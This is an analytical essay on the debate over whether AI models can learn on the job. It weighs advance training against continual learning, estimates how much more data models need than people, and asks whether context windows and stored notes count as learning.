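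The first half of the dilemma fails. Training a common skill in advance is worthwhile whenever F is less than m × L, even if the system could have learned the skill itself. Patel partly concedes this, since he accepts that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and other common tools. People, who are the best learners we know of, also train at length before they start work. Mowshowitz gives the example of American doctors, who need a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency so unprofitable that it requires subsidy. Their need for this training does not imply that they cannot learn on the job.

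Practice environments can also be worth buying if they earn back their price before they become obsolete. Suppose a company expects to have a system that learns on the job in three years, and can spend $1 billion now on practice environments that will bring in $2 billion over the next two years. It should buy them, even though they will be worthless by the fourth year. The purchase would make no sense if the company expected such a system next month, so Patel's argument does count against the very shortest forecasts. We can infer from the purchase that the company expects to earn its money back before such a system arrives, but little more about when it expects one.

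Patel often stresses that copies of an AI can pool what they learn, and he could have made a stronger argument from this advantage. If one copy could learn the spreadsheet program and pass the skill to all the others, the cost L would arise only once. Advance training would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than a single apprenticeship, and for most skills it would not. But customers have to agree to the sharing, and a commenter on an essay by willdepue expects that most large enterprises with valuable data will insist that AI companies retain none of it. New customers would also prefer a model that can already use a spreadsheet on its first day.

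Some people defend the training as a step towards an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. Patel compares this to the joke about the shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and makes it up in volume. People have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he finds it implausible that a researcher without a child's ability to learn will discover it. A reader of Patel's essay answered that such systems would only have to speed up the research that people already do. Patel also asks why a company with this plan would teach its models to make a consultant's slides. The likely reason is money, and another reader suggests that when OpenAI hired people from Wall Street to produce training data, it probably wanted specialised models to sell to wealthy customers soon.

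The dilemma also overlooks the possibility that training on enough different tasks could teach a model how to learn, much as someone who already plays four instruments picks up a fifth more quickly. A reader who replied to Patel raised this possibility and proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training. By June 2026 Patel had adopted a similar view. He now describes RLVR as producing an agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar problem and recover from setbacks, which makes it competent enough to start gaining experience in real work. If he is right, advance training is worthwhile because it is how a model becomes able to learn on the job.

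The December argument still holds on how much training each skill takes and how specific that training is. Companies that supply training data, such as Mercor and Surge, advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. According to Patel, each skill needs at least hundreds of experts. A developer might sensibly train even a brilliant learner to use Word before release, but that learner would not need hundreds of teachers.

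### Two students

Sutskever's doubts about advance training start from the puzzle that models do very well on hard tests, yet when asked to fix a bug, one may introduce a second, and when told about that, bring back the first. He told Patel that developers who want good scores may, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests. To explain why this could go wrong, he described two students. One wants to be the best at competitive programming and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem in existence and then generate more.

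Sutskever's analogy is sound as a judgment about people. A student who excels after 100 hours of practice has shown a talent that will probably be useful elsewhere. The other student's 10,000 hours did not make him any less talented, but we can't judge his talent from his results. Developers would give even a talented model the 10,000 hours, since all its copies would benefit. So the analogy supports Chollet's warning about inferring intelligence from skill, but it does not show that models lack the talent of the 100-hour student. For that, Sutskever relies on a separate claim, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which has to be tested on work the models have not practised.

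Sutton would do without a separate training phase. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, takes Sutton's position in their 2025 interview to be that language models cannot learn on the job, so we will need a new architecture however large they become. On this view, an agent with that architecture will learn as it goes, as animals do, and the present approach will be obsolete. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that the field needs the adjective only because it has gone a bit weird.

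Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with Javed, a former student, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it. They therefore think it is a big mistake to rely on synthetic, or computer-generated, training data. Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from a training method called continual backprop.

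The hypothesis that the world is too big for any fixed training to cover is hard to deny, but a job is much smaller than the world. Double-entry bookkeeping has changed little in centuries, while tax rates change every year or so, and a developer who regularly releases new versions can keep up with both. The hypothesis applies most strongly to facts that no new version will contain, such as which of a firm's clients always pays late. It does not include an estimate of how much of a job depends on such facts, and this is what Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about.

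Patel agrees with Sutton only in part. He compares imitating human text to using fossil fuels, which are not renewable but, he says, did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Patel thinks this imitation gives models a start from which they can learn better from experience. He expects language models to reach AGI first and their successors to follow Sutton's vision. This defence of training in advance is in tension with the dilemma.

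Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint about AI agents in October 2025. The software developer Simon Willison quotes him as saying "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to work through this and the agents' other deficits. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) reports that these include weakness with anything other than text, no process of reflection, and answers that vary too little. According to the notes, Karpathy does not expect bigger models or reinforcement learning on more kinds of task to fix these deficits, and thinks they require new algorithms.

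Unlike Sutton, Karpathy is wary of taking animals as the model. He says developers are building something more like "ghosts", by a process very different from the one that produced brains. Willison agreed that agents able to replace people would not arrive in 2025, but pointed out that very good coding agents already had. Programming suits advance training better than any other occupation, because a computer can check much of the work and repeat the exercise as often as necessary. Coding agents are therefore weak evidence about other jobs.

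Some commentators think that the comparison with human learning distracts from what models do well. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* considers existing systems to be AGI already and argues that continual learning, when it comes, will create a new type of AI and is not a bottleneck for the current one. A commenter called Nathan, responding to the essay of June 2026, compared the interest in continual learning to the bad career strategy of working on weaknesses instead of making the most of strengths. Patel replied that companies are right to keep scaling what works, but that the comparison with people shows what they still have to solve before AGI. Nathan's advice about what to build next is good, but a company could follow it and earn a fortune without settling whether its product is general.

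### Missing context or missing ability

An agent that cannot do a whole job may lack knowledge of the workplace, ability, or supporting software, such as tools to access the files or test its work. Only the first explanation directly supports Patel's argument, but people who use or sell these systems have reported evidence for all three.

The co-written essays are the clearest case of missing context. The model and the task stayed the same, and its suggestions improved once it had seen how Patel wrote. But this is one user's judgment of work on his own essays. In a comment on the essay, willdepue describes a similar problem in companies trying to adopt Claude. According to the comment, they "can hardly describe their workflows", and the amount of tacit knowledge gets in the way of good results. Giving the model notes does not help if nobody can write them, whereas a new employee could sit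 beside a colleague and watch. The comment gives no count of companies, so it does not show how common the problem is.

Greenblatt's example suggests that agents failed because they lacked ability. He wrote in mid-2025 that agents working alone on software failed to match people who had three hours for the task. Three hours leaves little time to learn on the job, so the people cannot have won mainly by learning. Greenblatt blamed the agents for being "generally dumb/confused" and guessed that problems like this, rather than a lack of learning, limited them on most useful tasks. Patel noted a year later that coding models had become able to handle longer and more ambitious problems, so Greenblatt's observation may become outdated. As models make fewer ordinary errors, errors from not knowing the workplace should make up a larger share of those that remain. Greenblatt could therefore have been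 right in 2025 and Patel right a few years later, even if the models' ability to learn never changed.

Claude Code shows how much the surrounding software matters. A reader who replied to Patel in December observed that programmers get far more from Claude through this tool than through an ordinary chat window, and that building it took serious engineering. Without such tools, people would have wrongly concluded that the models were useless for coding. The reader thought that models may already be capable of much other valuable work for which nobody has yet built the equivalent tools. Patel is impatient with such explanations. Borrowing an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and that AI that was really like a human worker would do so even faster. He therefore infers from slow adoption that the models lack something important.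 Perhaps they do, but a lack of reliability would slow sales just as much as an inability to learn.

Cursor Tab, the largest deployment in the debate, does keep learning. It suggests edits to programmers as they type and, according to Patel, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Every request teaches it the same thing: which suggestions programmers accept. Patel has not seen a model learn different things for different users this way, because a single session gives a person plenty to learn from but provides too little data to update a model's weights. Cursor's success therefore fits the distinction between common skills and local ones, since its weights are updated with what every customer teaches it, not with anything as specific as the biologist's lesson about her slides.

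An employer could find out why an agent falls short at a job by giving it the same files, tools and instructions as a new employee and comparing the two over six months. If the agent is already behind in the first week, it lacks the skills for the job. If it keeps up at first but falls behind by the third month, as the employee learns how the workplace runs, it lacks the ability to learn on the job.

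## How much more data models need than people

A system meets the learning definition if it masters a task with at most k times the experience a human novice needs. Choosing a sensible k requires knowing roughly how far models are from human efficiency. The best-known estimate comes from Patel's essay of June 2026. Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

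Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", but a ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens. An unpublished training set could be that large, but the published ones are much smaller. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong puts the training sets of leading open models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

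Researchers who study how children learn to talk report ratios that vary more widely. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words and that models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 to 10 trillion for many current models. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of 350 million words by college age, but warns that the comparison may mislead because people encounter words in a rich setting and models get only the text. Most of the spread comes from which model and age are compared, and the lowest ratio is a thousand.

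### Driving and robots

Patel makes two further comparisons, both with his own unsourced figures. He says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data to train their cars.

A rough check supports him for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. According to the LessWrong essay, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles would take only about 70 times the teenager's waking life, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are a loose measure of training data,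 since a company doesn't have to train on all of them.

The other comparison is with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Patel says people can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks. Human operators have an advantage because they have used their hands for decades and have to learn only the controls. But the learning definition also allows a robot any amount of earlier training, as long as it can then learn the new task within hours.

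### Would a larger model close the gap?

One explanation for the gap is that models are too small. Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model at about 5 trillion weights, and larger models do learn more from each token. To show that size cannot be the whole answer, he uses an equation from a 2022 DeepMind paper, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

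L is the loss, the average prediction error −log p on text the model has not seen. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated the constants A and B from experiments, along with the exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow, respectively.

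Because the last two terms are added together, enlarging the model shrinks A/N^α and does nothing to B/D^β. Consider a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for a given amount of computing. The cost of training is proportional to N × D, so 1 per cent more weights costs the same as 1 per cent more data. At the optimum, both must reduce the loss equally:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. The data term changes only slowly with D, so this permits a large cut in data:

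(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data for the same loss, which Patel rounds to ten. A model with 20 times more weights, by his figure as many as a human brain has synapses, would need only about 4.5 times less. He adds, correctly, that different constants would not change the nature of the result. If α and β are equal, the factor for an infinitely large model is 2^(1/β), which reaches 50,000 only if β is about 0.064, less than a quarter of the Chinchilla value.

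His starting point does make the possible saving look too small, because developers often train a model that is smaller than the optimum on more data. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a study published on Patel's website, frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense. If a model has a tenth of the optimal number of weights and ten times the data, which takes the same amount of computing, its size term is 3.4 times its data term, and the calculation above gives a saving of about 200 times. Ratios of 50,000 and 500,000 would fall to about 250 and 2,500, so Patel's conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin than he claims.

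The calculation also assumes one architecture and one kind of data, both different from the brain's. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) both point out that the equation treats every token as new, although a learner can study the same text repeatedly. The equation also uses loss to measure skill, and people do badly by that measure. The LessWrong essay notes that language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token in 2022. Patel infers that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The equation shows that enlarging today's models will not make them learn like people, but it can't place people on any curve, because nobody knows what loss would correspond to human abilities.

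### Evolution, the senses and the single session

Some people object that evolution trained us for hundreds of millions of years, so it is unfair to count only the data we see in one lifetime. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than that, because its roughly 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, fit into 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and objectives for the learning process.

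Sutskever makes a similar distinction in his 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks evolution may have equipped us well for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors always needed. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are recent, which suggests to him that people simply have a better way of learning than models do.

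The genome is too small to store a trained network, but it could encode a simple drive that greatly reduces the data a person needs. The LessWrong essay gives the example of curiosity. Game-playing programs used to fail at Atari games with rare rewards, until researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 then beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games. If evolution gave people many such drives, that would explain part of the gap, but a new employee would still start with drives that a model lacks.

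Another objection is that Patel counts only words, while a child also sees, hears and touches the world. He accepts that this raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. The LessWrong essay puts the human total higher, estimating that by age 12, a child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain.

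Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong essay, adds that deafblind people are about as competent as others wherever the missing senses are not directly relevant. He recalls that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual. Neither cites a study. If Byrnes's figure and the essay's are both right, the largest open text collections contain about seven times as much information as a blind child receives, far below the ratio of 50,000. But blind people's intelligence shows that people can become intelligent without most of this sensory data, so a count of raw bits is a poor measure of what a learner has to learn from.

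The objection most relevant to the learning definition is that Patel compares the wrong kind of learning. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (crescit_eundo, 2026), a discussion thread about his essay, a reader argues that the equivalent of a person picking up a new skill is in-context learning, which can work from a few examples or just one. Patel's essay partly answers this by saying that even a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't. The reader says that in-context learning teaches models new programming languages "just fine".

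They are probably describing different levels of skill. A model can write simple programs in an unfamiliar language after reading the manual, but developers who want expert performance still buy large amounts of training data. The reader also concedes that in-context learning is crude and gets worse as the input fills up. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) notes that in-context learning typically emerges only after a model has seen vastly more data than a child receives. The learning definition doesn't count that earlier data, but the need for it means that in-context learning has not made models efficient learners from the start.

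### The attempt to dissolve the gap

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is, in its terms, fine-tuning after almost two decades of pretraining. As evidence, it describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and monsters. Without that prior knowledge, players took over 20 minutes to finish the game instead of under two, and they explored almost at random.

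Frank's study suggests that this is part of the explanation, because children become more efficient learners as they get older. It uses parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In its model, a child's odds of saying a particular word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If κ were 1, every hour of speech would count equally. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and found a κ of about 1. The children may have been learning how to learn, or their brains may have been maturing. They may also just have become more talkative, since parents can report only the words they hear.

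The essay is right that how efficiently people learn depends heavily on what they already know, but the models in Frank's study did not learn faster as they gained knowledge. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of individual children's surroundings. With more data, the models made acceptable progress in grammar, but they improved less in meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text.

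By Patel's calculation, size is not a major reason that models need more data than people. The essay suggests that the brain may be about 15 times larger than one of the largest models, but by the Chinchilla equation that difference would reduce the data needed only about fourfold. Size is a more plausible explanation for cars. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses.

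Patel's argument does not address the essay's point about imagination. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises using those predictions. EfficientZero V2 played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score on 15 of them. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, while the human scored about 70,000. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training.

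Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. He says that even if AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, he would still care that it played 40 million. That is reasonable for comparing brains with algorithms. But the essay's choice to count only real experience suits the learning definition better, because real experience is limited at work. An accountant may go over a mistake in her head a hundred times, but her employer has to deal with only one real mistake.

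Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours with Waymo's data is unfair. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay agrees that some ideas are still missing. It gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. If that means two years around the clock, even this optimistic guess requires about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what the teenager needs.

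### Is the gap closing?

Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. The study on his website tested this by combining model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At its largest scale, better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

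These figures measure computing rather than data. Compute-optimal training divides extra computing about equally between weights and tokens, so a 3.7-fold saving in computing over six years suggests only about a 1.9-fold saving in tokens. At that rate, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century. However, the study used small models, and according to the study, some improvements matter only at a larger scale.

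Some gains in computing efficiency even came from using more data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla finding, which led developers to train smaller models on more text.

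For most of this period, developers had little reason to use less data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training datasets have grown by an average of 2.5 times a year. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of web text grows by only 3 per cent a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. They therefore tested how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person, with unlimited computing. Under the usual methods, too many passes through the text or too large a model made the results worse because the model began to memorise. Penalising large weights 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several models improved the results further. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best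 one. In a separate test on mathematical text, their approach did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary further training did with 73 billion.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens by training a series of models, each learning partly from the one before, and combining the predictions of the most useful ones. This was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline when measured by loss, and 16 times when measured by average accuracy on three tests. Yet the system answered only 49 per cent of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. A 12-year-old who has heard the same number of words would probably do much better.

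Methods published in less than a year have improved data efficiency by 5 to 16 times, which shows that part of the gap existed because researchers had neglected the problem. These gains cannot simply be multiplied together, because the methods overlap and the baselines differ, and nobody has shown that they hold for a frontier model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI systems that do AI research to close the rest of the gap, since people prove that efficient learning is possible. But it calls the past trend in training efficiency unclear.

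### What the gap implies for k

The ratio of 50,000 or more is not an estimate of k, because it compares pretraining with growing up, and the learning definition excludes both. k depends on how much experience a model needs for a new task once it is pretrained, which varies widely. For a new notation or a firm's rule about exchange rates, one example may be enough, so k is about 1 as long as the model retains the lesson. For skills that require further training, Patel says that a student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. That suggests a k between about 50 and several thousand, before counting the far larger number of tasks the model trains on.

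A high k matters most for skills that can be learned in only one workplace. Suppose a new bookkeeper needs 20 corrections to learn a client's habits, and the client gives one each working day. With k at 2, a model needs 40 corrections, which takes two months. With k at 600, as in the optimistic guess about driving, it needs 12,000, which would take 48 years. So the limit on k has to stay near 2 or 3, even though models cannot yet meet it for many skills.

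## Whether context windows and stored notes count as learning

One correction is enough to teach a model the bookkeeping firm's exchange-rate rule, if something stores the correction until Tuesday. AI companies now sell several ways to do this, most of them without changing the model's weights. Erden would not call this learning, since the network stays the same. But the firm uses a whole product, including its stored files and the software that retrieves them. If the learner is the product, a saved note is a lasting change in the learner. It is harder to say how much of what a person learns at work a product can store this way.

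### Six months in one window

The simplest method is to never end the session. A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take as input at once, and whatever fits in it stays available word for word. Transformer compares the 2-million-token window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 25 novels, and reports that several companies offer windows of between 1 and 2 million tokens. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that by November 2026 even the smallest model in Meta's range, Muse Ember, had a window of 1 million tokens.

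In a June 2026 essay on learning on the job, Patel presents the case for learning within a context window before he argues against it. People often say that a new employee is not worth her pay for the first six months. If the context window could hold those six months of experience, the argument goes, a model could become a useful employee within one very long session.

An office worker who spends two hours a day in conversation at 150 words a minute, reads for three hours at 200 words a minute, and writes 2,000 words would handle roughly 56,000 words a day, or 7 million over 125 working days. Three English words make about four tokens, so a session containing six months of the job's language would run to about 9.3 million tokens. At the slower rate that Patel assumes for everyday life, 2,000 words an hour, it would run to 2.7 million. Both figures exceed a window of 2 million tokens, but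 by less than a factor of five.

The text itself would take up only about 42 megabytes, but the model needs far more memory than that to use it. For every token in the input, each layer of the network computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which later tokens consult. The software saves them in what engineers call the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. Meta has published the design of its Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

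2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

where the first 2 covers keys and values. For 9.3 million tokens, the cache would occupy 4.8 terabytes. That is about six times the size of the model's own weights and would fill 60 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. (Llama's real window ends at 128,000 tokens, so this says nothing about whether the model could make sense of so much text.) DeepSeek-V3, another openly documented model, stores keys and values in a compressed form of about 70,000 bytes per token, which would reduce the total to about 0.66 terabytes, or eight chips.

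A change of design can therefore cut the storage a long memory needs to a seventh. But while customers share one set of weights, each worker's six months of work needs a separate cache, so a thousand Llama bookkeepers would need 4.8 petabytes in total.

The estimate also counts only language. If a screenshot takes 1,000 tokens and the model receives one every ten seconds, six months of office work adds 360 million tokens, almost 40 times as many as the words. Tone of voice would add more. Nurses and plumbers gain much of their experience through touch, and a transcript of a nurse's shifts would not include what it feels like when a needle enters a vein.

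Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. On Patel's podcast in 2026, he said that models get worse as their input grows because a developer may train them on short inputs and then serve them to customers with long ones. If that is the whole cause, developers can fix the problem by training on longer inputs, which is expensive but requires no new theory of learning.

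Patel draws a more pessimistic conclusion. He asks how training on office tasks will prepare a model to build a business from nothing if training on short tasks does not prepare it for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because poor transfer from short tasks to long ones doesn't imply poor transfer from one kind of task to another.

### Summaries and notes

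When a window fills up, the usual remedy is to replace the older part of the session with a summary. Fitting 9.3 million tokens into a window of 1 million means discarding about nine-tenths of the text, even if the summary leaves no room for new work. The model has to write the summary before it is clear which details will matter. The summary would probably keep the fact that the firm uses the invoice-date rate, but it might omit a remark from March that one supplier dates its invoices a week late, which somebody may need in September.

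*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation can work well enough if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights on the job. People in organisations rely on documentation too, and a developer could train models to write it well by rewarding them when their notes help with later tasks. The essay only sketches this training method and does not test it.

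Notes last longer than a summary because the software saves them outside the session and adds them to the input of later ones. Anthropic's announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that save what they learn as ordinary files, which they can search and edit with the same tools they use for other work. Several agents can share a store. A firm might let all its agents read its general rules but keep a separate file for each user that agents can also edit. The software logs every edit, so a manager can trace a mistaken entry to the session it came from and undo it, which an employer can't do with what an employee has learned. The memory feature entered public testing on April 23, 2026, according to *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide.

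Two weeks later Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered at the company's developer conference. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as mistakes that several agents keep making, and rewrites the notes accordingly. The developer can approve the changes before they take effect. Anthropic released the feature as a research preview, and developers had to request access.

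OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for a similar process in ChatGPT. Its first memory feature, in April 2024, saved little beyond what users explicitly asked it to remember, and the notes went out of date. From April 2025 a background process also drew on past conversations, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a much stronger version in *Dreaming*. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The AI newsletter Turing Post dates the release to June 4 and points out that this memory is in the system around the model and does not show that the model's weights can keep learning.

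Anthropic's customers report large gains from such notes. At the Japanese company Rakuten, agents with memory made 97 per cent fewer errors on the first attempt. At the legal AI company Harvey, agents with dreaming completed about six times as many tasks in tests, so they must have completed at most about a sixth of the tasks before. The lessons they saved included ways around problems with particular file types and tools. Such local knowledge is very useful, and new employees pick it up in their first weeks. But the seller chose which customers to quote, and Rakuten's agents improved by not repeating past mistakes, which requires the same situations to recur and so doesn't show that notes help a model do anything new.

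OpenAI's tests are narrower. They check whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, respects preferences such as vegetarianism, and keeps track of time. An assistant could pass all of them without getting better at any kind of work it could not do before.

### A textbook in the input

Byrnes thinks that notes cannot make up for frozen weights when the ideas are new. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, including people who are still learning. But a person's brain changes as she learns, and a network with fixed weights would have to imitate the effects of millions of such changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes considers this impossible, so he denies that a model can become a continual learner just by imitating people who learn.

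Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Someone puts several textbooks on the subject into the model's context window and asks a hard question that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, however long it is allowed to think, because every sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A student who doesn't know what a matrix is will get nothing from a page on eigenvectors, which are defined by what a matrix does to them. After some weeks of study, the page makes sense to her because her brain has changed, but the model's weights stay the same each time it reads the page.

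The technical part of the argument is that a model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, the model may run out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors.

A critic answered that a model that has worked out what a matrix is can write the idea down clearly and read it back, so that its early layers start from the result and its later layers can go further. The model could also write many explanations and keep the ones that helped, and reinforcement learning could make it better at this. Byrnes replied that such notes are only more pages of the textbook. He argued that textbooks already explain matrices well, and that nobody can write a page that explains eigenvectors in one reading to someone who doesn't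 know what a matrix is.

As Byrnes says, nobody has run the experiment. He points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worst in unusual private software whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways. Both facts fit his theory, but they would also be true if models learned from their input slowly and badly rather than not at all. His reply about the notes also seems too strong. A page that a model has written for itself, tested and rewritten fifty times could be much more useful to it than a textbook written for students.

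Even if Byrnes is right, the consequences for most jobs are limited, because a model doing accounts, like the professional saxophonist, already has the concepts it needs. The consequences are more serious for defining AGI as the ability to learn, because people can learn fields that did not exist when they were at school.

### The case for changing the weights

Patel has a more practical objection to leaving everything in the context window. In June 2026, he argued that a cache that keeps growing as the model learns from more users "is just not scalable", and that people do not learn by storing ever more exact recordings either. People compress their experience, and he thinks this helps them see what different cases have in common. He mentions people who can recall tables of random numbers years later, about as precisely as a model remembers its input.

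His point about cost is strong, as the thousand bookkeepers show, although companies can move the caches of idle workers to cheaper storage. The comparison with people is less exact, because the hippocampus keeps recent episodes separate for a while. The brain therefore also has something like a separate store for new experience, even if that store is made of connections too.

Compression by itself does not favour weights over notes, because an agent can compress twenty corrections to twenty invoices into one written rule. Weights have an advantage when nobody can put the skill into words, as with Patel's taste in editing or the biologist's ability to recognise a macrophage. An experiment at Georgia Tech, which Inc. Russia reported in November 2026, is consistent with this. Researchers invented news from 2030 to 2035, such as a Brazilian victory in the 2034 World Cup, and trained models on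 articles and questions about it. The gain over rival methods was greatest on questions that required connecting several events. But the models sometimes lost exact figures, such as the wind speed of a hurricane, and an ordinary database search still worked better for those.

Patel also thinks that not updating a model's weights wastes the experience it gains in use. He estimates that AI companies spend 30 to 50 per cent of their computing on serving customers, and that hardly any of this work improves the model. But a developer finds out what customers want and which mistakes the model makes in real organisations only when the model is in use. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

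### Retraining as a collective

The most conventional way to use this experience is to collect it and train the next version on it. The lessons last as long as the developer keeps them in the training data, but this method suits common skills better than one firm's rules.

In a comment on Patel's December 2025 essay, a reader argues that individual agents may not need to learn well at all, because the whole collection of agents can be thought of as the learner. The collective would notice that it keeps failing at some task, use thousands of AI engineers to build practice environments, train in them, and update the models. It might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies would be collecting that data at once, so it could learn a new job sooner.

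Having many copies can make up for needing more corrections when the skill is common. A person who needs 20 corrections and gets one each working day learns the skill in four weeks. The collective needs 20,000 corrections, but 20,000 copies can gather them in a day. Extra copies do not help with learning the habits of a single client, who still gives only one correction a day. The comment itself gives winning a war as an example of this general limit, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

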